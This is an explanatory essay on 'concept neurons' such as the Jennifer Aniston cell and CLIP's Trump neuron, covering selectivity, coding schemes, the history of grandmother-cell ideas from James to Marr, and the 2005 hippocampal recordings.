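# The Jennifer Aniston neuron, the Donald Trump neuron, and what finding a neuron for a concept explains

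## What it means to find a neuron for a concept

The Jennifer Aniston neuron is a nerve cell that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). It was in an epilepsy patient's hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. It fired in response to every picture of the actress on her own, but little or not at all in response to other faces, landmarks and animals.

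The Donald Trump neuron is part of CLIP, an AI model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues reported the neuron in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). It responds strongly to photographs and caricatures of Trump, and more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

It is natural to call each of these "a neuron for" a person. It is not obvious what researchers learn by finding one, although the phrase sounds like an explanation of how a brain or a program recognises somebody.

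### Firing and activation

Nerve cells pass information to one another mainly as sequences of brief electrical impulses, or spikes (Földiák, *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, 2002). A fine wire placed close to a cell detects these spikes. Spikes are much alike, so researchers measure the cell's firing rate, which is the number of spikes in a given time. A cell "responds" to a picture if it fires clearly more after the picture appears than before. When a wire picks up several neighbouring cells and researchers cannot tell their spikes apart, they call the recording a multi-unit.

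An artificial neuron takes numbers from the previous layer of a network, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a worked example. The incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer receives the same three numbers but has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

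An image classifier is a network of such neurons that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each label on a list, such as "ski resort" or "airport". Training on many labelled pictures adjusts the weights until the right label tends to get the highest score. Nobody decides in advance what the neurons between the input and the output should respond to, so people study them after training to find out.

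Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the whole picture. Each filter outputs a map of where it found a match. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" should mean the whole map, also known as a channel, or a single position in it. Here, a channel counts as one neuron, and "unit" means either a single recorded nerve cell or a single artificial neuron.

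Nerve cells and artificial neurons are only loosely comparable. A nerve cell produces spikes over time, and its firing rate cannot go below zero. An artificial neuron produces one number per input, or a map of numbers, and these values can be well below zero before the final activation function. Goh and colleagues found that even the negative values of CLIP's neurons often had a recognisable meaning, which has no counterpart in a nearly silent nerve cell.

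Researchers' access to brains and artificial networks differs even more. In the 2005 study, doctors placed the electrodes where they needed them to locate the patients' seizures, and each session lasted about half an hour. A researcher can show an artificial network a million pictures, record every unit's activation for each one, look up every weight, and switch off any unit.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how seriously to take the likeness. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a survey of methods that neuroscience and AI research could share, group a "Halle Berry" cell from the 2005 recordings with an airplane-detecting unit from an artificial network. They present both as examples of the hypothetical "grandmother neuron", which responds when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht says she finds it "a little bit weird" to treat CLIP's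 units as analogous to the Halle Berry cell. CLIP has to connect pictures with the meanings of captions to succeed at its training task, so units with abstract preferences are less surprising there, though she does find it surprising that some of those preferences end up in one unit.

### Selectivity and invariance

Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one kind of stimulus than to others. Invariance is how consistently it responds to different pictures, drawings or names of the same thing.

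To call a unit an Aniston neuron is to claim that it is both selective and invariant, and a unit can have either property without the other. A cell that fires to one publicity photograph of Aniston and to nothing else, including other photographs of her, is extremely selective, but it may be detecting a hairstyle or a patch of background. A cell that fires to any human face, from any angle and in any light, is invariant, but its response carries no information about who is in the picture.

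Invariance also comes in degrees. Cells in the higher visual areas of monkeys tolerate some change in an object's size, position and viewing angle. Responding to a pencil sketch requires more invariance, and responding to a written name requires more still, because the name shares no visual features with a face. Goh and colleagues contrast two artificial units. One, in an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The other, in CLIP, responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider".

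In their 2005 paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues call a unit invariant if it is activated "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" by different pictures of one individual, landmark or object. A unit that meets this definition can still respond to someone else, so the definition is weaker than the phrase "Jennifer Aniston neuron" suggests.

### Precision and recall

Putting a number on selectivity is harder than it looks, because there are at least two reasonable numbers and they can be far apart.

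Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show Aniston, and a unit fires to 9 of those 10 and to 9 of the other 990. Its recall, or hit rate, is 90%. The unit did not fire to about 99% of the pictures without her, which sounds like excellent selectivity, but its precision is only 50%, because 9 of the 18 pictures it fired to show Aniston. Someone who could see only the unit's output and guessed "Aniston" each time it fired would be right half the time.

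Precision depends on the mix of pictures as well as on the unit. If the same unit were tested on a million pictures, still with only 10 of Aniston, and responded at the same rates, it would still fire to 9 of the 10, so recall would stay at 90%. But it would also fire to roughly 9,100 pictures of other things, and its precision would drop to about a tenth of one per cent. A precision figure therefore means little unless we also know what proportion of the test pictures were relevant, and that proportion is usually much higher in a laboratory than in ordinary life.

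High precision can also mislead when a unit misses most examples of a concept. A unit that fires to just one of the 10 Aniston pictures and to nothing else has a precision of 100%, but misses the other nine. Similarly, Gale, Martin and Blything (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on units of AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, and found that precision overstated the units' selectivity. Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high rate of false alarms, or both.

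All of these figures also depend on the threshold the researcher picks for counting a neuron as firing, since its responses vary in strength. A lower threshold counts more pictures of Aniston but also more pictures of other things, and a higher one counts fewer of both.

### Local, distributed and sparse codes

What a single unit's activity means depends on how the whole population of units represents people. In a local code, one unit's activity is enough to identify which thing is present, while a distributed code requires the pattern across many units. In a sparse code, which lies between the two, each thing activates a small fraction of the units, and each unit responds to a small fraction of things.

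Here are three units, each either active (1) or silent (0), and four people whom they have to represent.

| Person | Local code | Distributed code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 |
| Ben | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Cleo | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Dan | no unit left | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 |

The local code can represent only three people with three units, so Dan would need a fourth. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that this is a general weakness, since a local code can represent at most as many things as it has on-off units. A local code may still use several units for one person, as long as none of them is also used for somebody else. The distributed column includes all four people, but no single unit is enough to identify any of them. If the first unit is active, the person is Ann or Ben, and if it is silent, the person is Cleo or Dan. In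 the sparse column, Dan can be included because he shares two units with Ann and Ben.

Three units are too few to show the advantage of sparseness. With 100 units, a local code can represent 100 people. A code that activates exactly 5 units for each person has about 75 million possible patterns, and one that uses every combination of units has about 10^30. Földiák compares a local code to the keys of a keyboard, one per letter, and a dense distributed code to the strings of ones and zeros that a computer stores for those letters.

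Besides capacity, codes differ in how learning about one item affects others. In a local code, a new fact about Ann is easy to attach, because only one unit has to be connected and nothing else is disturbed. For the same reason, nothing learned about Ann carries over to anyone who resembles her. Codes that share units allow that kind of generalisation, but they also allow mix-ups. If Ann and Ben walk in together, the sparse code in the table produces 1 1 0, which is the pattern for Dan. Földiák calls such falsely signalled items "ghosts".

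The table also shows that recording one unit reveals little about the code it belongs to. The third unit fires only to Cleo in both the local and the sparse code, so a researcher who records only that unit can't tell which of the two codes it belongs to. Even in the distributed code, the first unit would look like an Ann neuron if the researcher happened to have no photograph of Ben, because it would fire only to Ann in the test.

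Selectivity and sparseness are different properties, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A unit is selective if it responds to only a few of the things shown (reading down the table), while the response to a particular thing is sparse if only a few units fire (reading along a row). If a hundred units fired only to Ann, each would be highly selective, but a picture of Ann would activate all hundred.

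A system can also recognise something even when nobody can find a unit for it. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the company's announcement of the CLIP findings, reports that CLIP can often tell when a photograph was taken in San Francisco. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. They suspect that the information is held in a pattern across many units.

### Four questions behind "a neuron for X"

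Somebody who says that a unit is "a neuron for X" might mean any of these:

- The unit responds to X.
- It responds to little else.
- The system uses the unit when it deals with X.
- We know how the unit's response to X is built from its inputs.

Each is a separate question with its own kind of evidence, and all four apply to every finding in the sections that follow.

Whether a unit responds to X is a question of recall and invariance, and is the easiest of the four to check. The test requires many pictures of X that differ as much as possible.

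Showing that the unit responds to little else is much harder, because no experiment can test every possible stimulus. The patient with the Aniston cell saw 87 pictures in the session. Földiák had pointed out three years earlier that if a cell responds to very few of the tested stimuli, that is not conclusive evidence of extremely narrow tuning, since nobody knows how it would respond to the others. He also describes a bias in the opposite direction. Experimenters who cannot find anything that excites a cell move on to the next one, so the most selective cells may be missing from the data.

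Researchers studying artificial networks don't face the time limit, but they can still miss some of what a unit responds to. One of OpenAI's two tools for studying CLIP collected the dataset pictures that activate a unit most strongly. Those pictures don't show what makes the unit respond moderately.

To learn whether the system uses the unit, someone has to interfere with it. The simplest way is ablation, which means removing or silencing the unit and seeing how behaviour changes. In an experiment that Feucht and Bau describe, removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Recording a unit's activity can't show whether the system uses it. An artificial neuron could detect Aniston with perfect precision and recall, but if its outgoing weights were all zero, it would have no effect on anything the network does.

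The reverse can happen too. In the distributed code above, the first unit is not "for" anybody, but silencing it changes the patterns for Ann and Ben to 0 1 1 and 0 0 0, neither of which stands for anyone in the table.

He and colleagues warn that a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the part did nothing. They also distinguish ablation from a more refined experiment, in which the researcher replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. If the system's behaviour changes, then altering that component is sufficient to change it, but the system might produce the same behaviour by other means. Researchers commonly run such experiments on artificial networks, but neuroscientists mostly cannot run them on brains.

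The remaining question is how the response comes about. Földiák mentions cells that appear selective for faces but might be responding either to the full arrangement of a face or merely to two roughly aligned bars, since most faces have eyebrows. In either case, the cell could respond the same way to a test set of ordinary photographs. Without an endless supply of odd test pictures, we would need to know what feeds into the cell to tell which it is. Földiák concludes that a full description of such cells will need far more detail about their connections and the simpler cells that supply them. In an artificial network, we can read all the weights. But from the weights of Feucht and Bau's toy neuron, we can learn only that it depends mostly on its third input. To understand what that means, we would have to know what the third input responds to, and so on back to the picture.

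## From pontifical cells to grandmother cells, 1890 to 1982

The idea that one cell might stand for something complex began as a suggestion about consciousness as a whole, before any recording could test it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James discussed how the many separate events in a brain could add up to a single thought. He described one possibility, a master cell, "one central or pontifical one to which our consciousness is attached". All the other cells would act on it, and their effects would combine there.

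The British physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the pontifical cell in *Man on His Nature* (1940) and proposed instead "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". James's cell was supposed to serve everything a person is aware of, while a grandmother cell would stand for only one thing. But James's and Sherrington's ideas already differ in the way that local and distributed codes do, over whether information spread across many cells ever has to come together in one.

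Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, names this convergence as one of two old ideas behind the grandmother cell. The other is the labelled line, the idea that a cell's connections, not the rhythm of its spikes, determine what its activity stands for. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Müller argued that exciting a given type of nerve always produces the same type of experience, whatever excites it. In 1927, Adrian and Matthews found a labelled line in a single fibre of a conger eel's optic nerve. The fibre's impulses signalled light on one part of the retina. This label specified only a location, but recordings from frogs in the 1950s suggested that a label could be much more specific.

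### Detectors in the frog's eye

Ganglion cells are the retina's output cells, and their long fibres form the optic nerve. Each has a receptive field, the region of the retina where a change in light affects its firing. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow reported on these cells in frogs. Marr (1982) quotes his later account of the work in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*. One type of cell fired most vigorously when Barlow moved a black disc rapidly back and forth in its field. The disc was about a degree across, roughly twice the apparent width of the moon. An intact frog that sees such a disc turns towards it, jumps and snaps. Barlow concluded that the cells were "bug detectors", and that much of the machinery for feeding might be in the eye itself.

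Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, doubted that the eye sends the brain a point-by-point copy of the image. A frog has about a million light receptors but only half a million ganglion cells, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors, so a copy would be very blurred. Spots of light, the usual test stimulus, might therefore be a poor test of what the cells do. So they placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, around the frog's eye and used magnets to slide discs, squares and other objects over its inner surface while recording from single fibres.

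They found four groups of fibres. One responded to sharp edges that entered the field and stayed there, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth, which they called net convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. When they moved a dark square with 8° sides through the receptive field of one of these detectors, which was about 7° wide, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first but did not respond if a straight edge did.

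Their best-known test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph in front of the eye produced no response, but moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent one. The response disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They suggested that this was what one would expect of "a system for detecting an accessible bug".

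This is stronger evidence of selectivity than a list of things that excite a cell, because the experimenters tried hard to find similar things that didn't excite it. The match with the frog's behaviour also suggests a use for the cells, although nobody removed them to see whether the frog stopped catching flies. The name "bug detector" is still too strong because, as Marr points out in the last part of *Vision* (1982), the frog detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size, not flies. Lettvin and colleagues had already noted that a frog will leap at a dangled piece of meat and will starve among food that doesn't move. In a pond, most small, moving, black spots are presumably edible, so a frog can manage without representing flies as such.

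Other researchers were slow to accept the findings. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled discussing the work with Keffer Hartline, who had pioneered the study of receptive fields in the frog. Barlow thought that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of it at first.

### Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy

The frog's detectors were in its retina. In cats and monkeys, whose retinal cells mostly seemed less specialised, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that selectivity increased in stages after the eye. Cells early in the pathway respond in opposite ways to light in the centre and light in the surround, so a spot in the centre might excite a cell while light around it suppresses the response. In the visual cortex, cells they called simple respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place. Complex cells respond to a particular angle anywhere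 within a larger patch. Cells they called hypercomplex were more selective still, for example about where a line ended.

Hubel and Wiesel also suggested how each stage might be built from the one before. If several cells whose centre-surround fields lie in a row feed the same cortical cell, that cell will respond best to a bar along the row. If several simple cells with the same preferred angle but different positions feed a complex cell, the complex cell will keep responding when the bar's position changes. This addressed the remaining question behind "a neuron for X", which is how a response comes about, but they inferred the wiring from the responses and did not trace the connections.

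If selectivity and invariance both increase at every stage of this scheme, cells several stages further on might respond to whole objects. At the end of their 1965 paper, Hubel and Wiesel wrote that how far the analysis could go was "anyone's guess", and that the three cortical areas studied so far went only a short way towards explaining the shapes people see in everyday life.

### Konorski's gnostic units

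In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski observed that people and animals ordinarily notice faces, animals and objects rather than lines, edges and corners. He therefore proposed that the highest levels of each sensory system contain "gnostic" units, from the Greek for knowledge, each responsible for one such perception. He expected each perception to have more than one unit, so losing a single cell would not matter. He also proposed that the units for each category lie together in a "gnostic field".

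Gross identifies three lines of evidence behind the proposal:

- Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy suggested how cells could become more selective from one stage to the next.
- Karl Pribram, Mortimer Mishkin and others had found that damage to a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe, impairs its ability to tell visual stimuli apart. Most researchers who recorded from visual cells had never heard of this area.
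- Some people with brain damage develop agnosias, which means that they fail to recognise things although they can still see them. Konorski knew from his own clinical work and from the literature that an agnosia can affect a single category, such as faces, and often goes with damage in a particular place.

He drew a map from this, with a field for faces in the ventral temporal cortex and one for spatial relations in the posterior parietal cortex. Other fields were for small objects that can be handled, large objects, animals, written signs and human voices. He predicted that destroying a field would produce an agnosia for its category.

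Gross considers the map remarkably close to what researchers later found by recording from monkeys and scanning people, and he credits Konorski with predicting category-specific agnosias that others described afterwards. However, this evidence mainly supports the fields. If damage to an area abolishes face recognition, the area is probably needed for recognising faces, but its cells could be using either a local or a distributed code, since destroying the area would destroy both. Only the hierarchy suggested that single cells represent single perceptions, and that was an extrapolation from cells that responded to lines.

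Few people noticed at the time. Gross reviewed the book favourably in *Science* in 1968, but for at least a decade almost everyone who cited it was interested in its chapters on learning.

### Lettvin's parable

Jerry Lettvin, of the frog experiments, did not know of Konorski's proposal when he invented the grandmother cell. He was teaching a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the biological foundations of perception and knowledge, and told his students a tall tale about how neurons might represent individual objects. Gross dates the tale to about 1969 in the text of his article but to 1967 in the abstract. The later date fits better, because the novel from which Lettvin borrowed a character came out in 1969, and Konorski's book, which the abstract places "a few years earlier" than the tale, came out in 1967. The surviving version comes from a letter that Lettvin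 sent Barlow in 1995.

In the story, Lettvin's second cousin Akakhi Akakhievitch is a great but unknown neurosurgeon in the Urals who believes that specific cells contain ideas. He looks for the cells that contain the idea of a mother, and finds some 18,000 that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, seen from in front or behind, upside down, or shown in a caricature, photograph or abstraction. He is writing up his data and expecting a Nobel prize when Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*, staggers in as a patient. Portnoy's complaint is largely about his mother, and Akakhievitch takes the opportunity to remove all of Portnoy's mother cells.

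When Portnoy wakes up, the surgeon questions him. He remembers his father, but not who his father was married to. He remembers a red dress that walked around the house with slippers under it, but not who wore it. He remembers loving the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights, and the screaming when he went out with girls his family disapproved of, but not who cooked or who screamed. He still understands what a mother is, and has lost only his memory of his own. Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells.

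As an experiment, the joke is more complete than most of the later work that borrowed its name. Akakhievitch finds cells that respond to mothers in every form and to nothing else, then tests their causal role by removing them and checking what the patient can no longer do. The recordings suggested that the cells stood for mothers in general, but Portnoy keeps that general idea and loses the concept of his own mother, so the responses alone could not have shown exactly what the cells did. Akakhievitch never asks how 18,000 cells came to respond to a live mother, a stuffed one and a caricature alike.

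Lettvin described far more than one cell, unlike the caricature of the grandmother-cell theory, in which a person forgets their grandmother after losing a single neuron. Gross's definition also allows many grandmother cells for the same grandmother, all with the same response properties.

### Hands and faces

While Lettvin's term was spreading around MIT, Charles Gross and his colleagues were recording from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys there. In 1969 they described a cell that responded to dark rectangles, but much more strongly to a cut-out of a monkey's hand. The more a shape resembled a hand, the more strongly the cell responded. They published a fuller paper in 1972. Gross counts these papers as the first reports of cells that respond selectively to hands and faces.

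Konorski took the cells as confirmation of his gnostic units, but Gross acknowledges that the finding was not wholly independent of the prediction. He thinks his group's observations were "probably primed" by knowing Konorski's ideas, by the nearby work of Lettvin and of Hubel and Wiesel, and by local talk about grandmother cells. An experimenter who expects hand cells is more likely to try a hand as a stimulus. Such expectations affect which kinds of selectivity people find, though the cells' responses are just as real. Other laboratories began to replicate and extend the results about ten years later.

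Gross nevertheless holds that most face cells fail the strict definition of a grandmother cell, which requires a cell to respond to only one face, whatever its size, orientation and colour. Even the most selective face cells usually respond to several people's faces, though more weakly to some than to others. They also differ in which aspects of a face affect them. These cells seem more like a group that identifies a face by its joint pattern of activity. An ensemble of what Gross calls "grandmother or near grandmother cells" may then represent a particular grandmother.

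Researchers found many face cells but little good evidence of cells for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit and tree branches. If gnostic units were the general method of recognising objects, we would expect those cells too. Gross suggests that faces are a special case because monkeys have more need to tell apart individual faces than individual bananas, and because faces are more alike than the members of other categories. If monkeys were under strong enough pressure to distinguish bananas, they would probably have banana cells that responded in varying degrees to different features of bananas. On this account, a face cell is a specialised member of a distributed code, and its narrow preference reflects how finely the animal has to distinguish faces.

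### Barlow's cardinal cells

Barlow took a position between Sherrington's democracy and James's pope in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology*. His neuron doctrine is the claim that perception should be explained at the level of single cells. In a passage Marr quotes, Barlow wrote that describing what a nerve cell transmits to other cells, and how it responds to what they transmit, gives "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". He argued that nothing else in the brain observes this activity, so the activity itself must be the basis of behaviour. He objected to saying that a cell's firing "reflects" or "monitors" thinking, because the activities of neurons "quite simply, are thought processes".

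Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists this as the first of five principles that Barlow called dogmas. He also proposed that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, and that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the many high-level neurons. Each of these neurons, he proposed, stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word, and faster firing indicates greater certainty that the pattern is present.

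Barlow called them cardinal cells, because there are more cardinals than popes and they rank lower. He rejected the grandmother cell because he thought a single cell could not represent the many dimensions of what someone sees. A person might see their grandmother smiling by a window in a blue coat one day and asleep in a chair the next. If each complete scene needed its own cell, the brain would soon run out of cells. With cardinal cells, it can combine a few to represent each scene and reuse them for others, as a writer reuses words in different sentences. This is a sparse code, as described in the previous section.

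The difference between a cardinal cell and a grandmother cell is therefore smaller than it sounds. A brain with cardinal cells might well contain a cell that responded to one's grandmother in any coat or chair, as long as other cells represented the coat and the chair. Barlow also claimed that describing what the cells do is enough to understand what the brain does. David Marr attacked this claim, which doesn't depend on how many cells are active.

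### Marr's question

Marr had once shared the enthusiasm. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He came to feel that even if the theory was correct, it did not explain much about movement. It implied that a versatile mechanical arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but it did not show what to put in the memory or how to program the arm.

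He had the same complaint about visual cells. In the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr asks the reader to suppose "that one actually found the apocryphal grandmother cell", which he defines in a footnote as a cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, and then asks, "Would that really tell us anything much at all?" He answers that we would know that it existed, but not why, or even how a brain could build one from the simpler cells that physiologists had already found. Gross's hand cells had left researchers in almost the same position. Marr argues that if they really understood how such a cell worked, they should be able to program one on a computer, and finding the hand cells hadn't enabled anyone to do that.

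Marr wanted an explanation to begin with the problem the system solves. He called this level the computational theory, and distinguished it from the procedure that solves the problem and the hardware that carries out the procedure. He wrote that studying neurons alone was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

For example, he described part of the retina's job with the formula ∇²G * I. I is the brightness of the image at each point, G blurs the image slightly, ∇² compares each point with its surroundings, and the asterisk means that the combined filter is applied all over the image. A row of six points with brightnesses 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 shows how the comparison works without the blur. Adding each inner point's two neighbours and subtracting twice the point itself gives 0, 6, −6, 0. The change of sign from 6 to −6 marks the edge between the dark and bright parts.

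This explains cells with opposed centres and surrounds in a way that a list of the stimuli that excite them most does not. The formula specifies what the cells compute, and finding edges shows why the result is useful. Anyone can program the formula, and the engineer Graham Nudd built a silicon chip that did the same computation at television speed. Physiologists had called such a cell a blob detector, but the formula shows that it also responds to a line, an edge or two blobs, so they had named it after only one of the many things that excite it.

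### What a defender could answer

A defender of single-cell recording in 1982 had several replies, some from Marr's own book. One was that discovering that a kind of cell exists can be important. Karl Lashley, an influential psychologist, had argued that what mattered was how much of the brain was working, not which part. Marr describes this as treating the brain as "a kind of thinking porridge", and in the final part of *Vision* he credits Barlow, Lettvin, Hubel and Wiesel with helping to overturn it. A cell that fired only to one's grandmother would have ruled out the view that the brain never makes her identity explicit in a single cell. No one had found such a cell by 1982, and the Jennifer Aniston recordings came 23 years later.

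Physiologists had also considered "how" and "why". Hubel and Wiesel had proposed how input from cells earlier in the visual pathway could produce the responses of simple cells, though there was no comparable proposal for hand cells. The frog researchers had connected their detectors to feeding. Marr allowed that physiologists could say "in a rather general way" why detecting edges would be useful to a brain, by appealing to economy, but he thought this fell well short of a theory of what vision has to achieve.

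Passing the programming test would not by itself explain the brain either, because a computer might recognise grandmothers by a method that no brain uses. Marr raises a version of this problem in a dialogue with an imaginary critic, who suggests that there could be two theories of the same ability, one much better than the other, and that neurons might only be able to carry out the worse one. Marr agrees, and thinks this has probably happened already with the task of recovering an object's shape from its shading. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for the task, and computers could solve them in simple cases. People are not very good at it, and may rely on crude assumptions that are often false.

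The defender could reasonably take this as a concession, since a researcher who knew only the better theory would be wrong about the brain, and recordings are one way to discover the error. Marr disagreed partly about the order of work. He thought researchers should first find representations and procedures that worked and fitted experiments on human perception, and only then look for them in neurons.

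## The 2005 recordings of the Jennifer Aniston neuron

Gross found his hand and face cells in monkeys, because researchers seldom have a medical reason to put wires into a human brain. Epilepsy can be such a reason, as Leila Reddy explains in *Visual Representations in the Human MTL*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate that tissue, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures.

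The electrodes usually go into the medial temporal lobe, where most such seizures start. This region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and people with severe damage to it have trouble forming lasting memories of new facts and events. Itzhak Fried, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran fine wires through the electrodes to record the activity of individual cells. Patients spent a week or more on the ward and were willing to take part in experiments while they waited.

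### Animal cells and a Clinton cell

In *Category-specific visual responses of single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000) reported that 14% of 427 cells from such patients responded selectively to categories of pictures, such as animals, faces, famous people, or houses and natural scenes. When they used a single cell's firing rate to predict the category, the average probability of error was 0.24.

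Gabriel Kreiman described further recordings in his doctoral thesis, *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition, imagery* (2002). He sorted the pictures into nine categories before looking at any responses. A cell counted as an animal cell only if it responded more to animals than to other categories, and about equally to the different animals.

Other cells responded to only one or a few pictures. A cell in one patient's amygdala responded to three of more than fifty pictures, all of Bill Clinton: a black-and-white drawing of him laughing, a colour photograph of his smiling face, and a photograph of him next to Hillary Clinton, greeting an actress. Kreiman had included the last one by mistake, as he had meant to show only one person per picture. The cell did not respond to George Bush senior, George Washington or John F. Kennedy, so it was not responding to presidents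 in general.

Kreiman noted that he had not tested the word "Clinton" or pictures of Hillary Clinton alone. Another cell fired only to a drawing of Curly from *The Three Stooges*, and he wrote that he did not even know whether it would respond to the planet Jupiter. He also warned that "nice" examples could mislead readers, because most of the 1,000 or so cells he had recorded were not selective for any picture or category.

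### A search in two stages

Kreiman had found the Clinton cell partly by luck. Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who included Kreiman, Reddy, Fried and Christof Koch, designed the 2005 experiment to look for such cells systematically. They recorded from eight patients aged 17 to 47, with up to 64 recording wires per patient.

A program sorted each wire's spikes by their shape, and the researchers then judged whether each group of similar spikes came from one cell or from several (a multi-unit). In the paper's supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, they explain that their older equipment had usually missed very selective cells because it relied on detection thresholds that they set at the start of an experiment, when those cells were not firing. The new equipment stored the whole signal, so they could look for spikes afterwards.

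The first stage, a screening session, usually took place early in the morning. Patients saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers had chosen some of these after asking about the patient's interests. In *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* (2013), Quian Quiroga recalls expecting more cells to respond to familiar things. With a patient obsessed with the *Rocky* films, he tried one character after another until a cell fired in response to Mr. T.

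When a neuron in a football fan fired in response to a photograph of Diego Maradona, Quian Quiroga could not tell at first whether it was responding to Maradona, the ball or the green turf. After spending three to five hours analysing the screening data, the researchers addressed this problem in a second stage by showing three to eight views of each person or thing that had produced a response. They varied the clothing, size and viewing angle as much as they could. The 21 testing sessions used an average of 89 pictures each, mostly showing about 14 people or things.

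In both stages, each picture appeared six times in random order, for one second at a time. Patients pressed a key to say whether it contained a human face. They were almost always right, so they were paying attention, but the task did not require them to recognise anyone.

### The response threshold and the ROC test

For each picture, the researchers counted a unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and took the median of the six showings. They counted this as a response if it met two conditions:

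- The median was at least two spikes.
- It was more than five standard deviations above the unit's average count in an equally long period before the pictures appeared.

The Aniston cell fired an average of 0.02 spikes before a picture appeared, and the five-standard-deviation threshold was 0.82 spikes, so the two-spike minimum was the stricter requirement. Because the test used the median, a burst on one or two of the six showings would not count if the cell was silent on the rest.

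The researchers tested invariance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold for counting a unit as firing, so they didn't have to choose one. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of Aniston produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means that every Aniston picture produced a stronger response than any picture of something else, while 0.5 is what we would expect by chance.

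The researchers compared this area with the areas for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures. They called a unit invariant only if its area was larger than all 99. Suppose a cell fired to one of seven Aniston photographs and was silent for the other 86 pictures in the session. Its area would be 0.57, but about eight of the random sets would include that photograph and have the same area, so the cell would not count as invariant.

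However, a cell can pass the test without high precision. If it fired equally to all seven Aniston photographs and to ten of the other 80 pictures, its area would be 0.94, the median among the units that passed, but only 41% of the pictures it fired to would show Aniston. Most of the real units were more selective. The units that responded to anything responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three per session.

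### What they found

The researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were multi-units. Of the 993, 132 (about 13%) responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those passed the invariance test. The parahippocampal gyrus and entorhinal cortex in the table are neighbouring areas through which the hippocampus receives much of its information.

| Region | Responsive units | Invariant units |
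|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 60 | 27 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 20 | 11 |
| Amygdala | 30 | 8 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 22 | 5 |
| Total | 132 | 51 |

Of the 51 invariant units, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. Eight of them responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The researchers also showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight units responded to both an individual and the matching name, but to no other name.

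The Jennifer Aniston neuron was a cell in the left posterior hippocampus. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of her appeared, a rate of about 16 per second. Before pictures appeared, it fired roughly once every 35 seconds. It responded to all seven photographs of Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures, so the area under its ROC curve was 1.00.

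Three of those other pictures showed Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. The researchers counted them as pictures of something else, so they did not lower the score. If they are counted as pictures of Aniston, and the cell responded as little to them as to the rest, its hit rate is 70% and the area under its ROC curve falls to about 0.85. The cell therefore did not reliably detect Aniston's presence.

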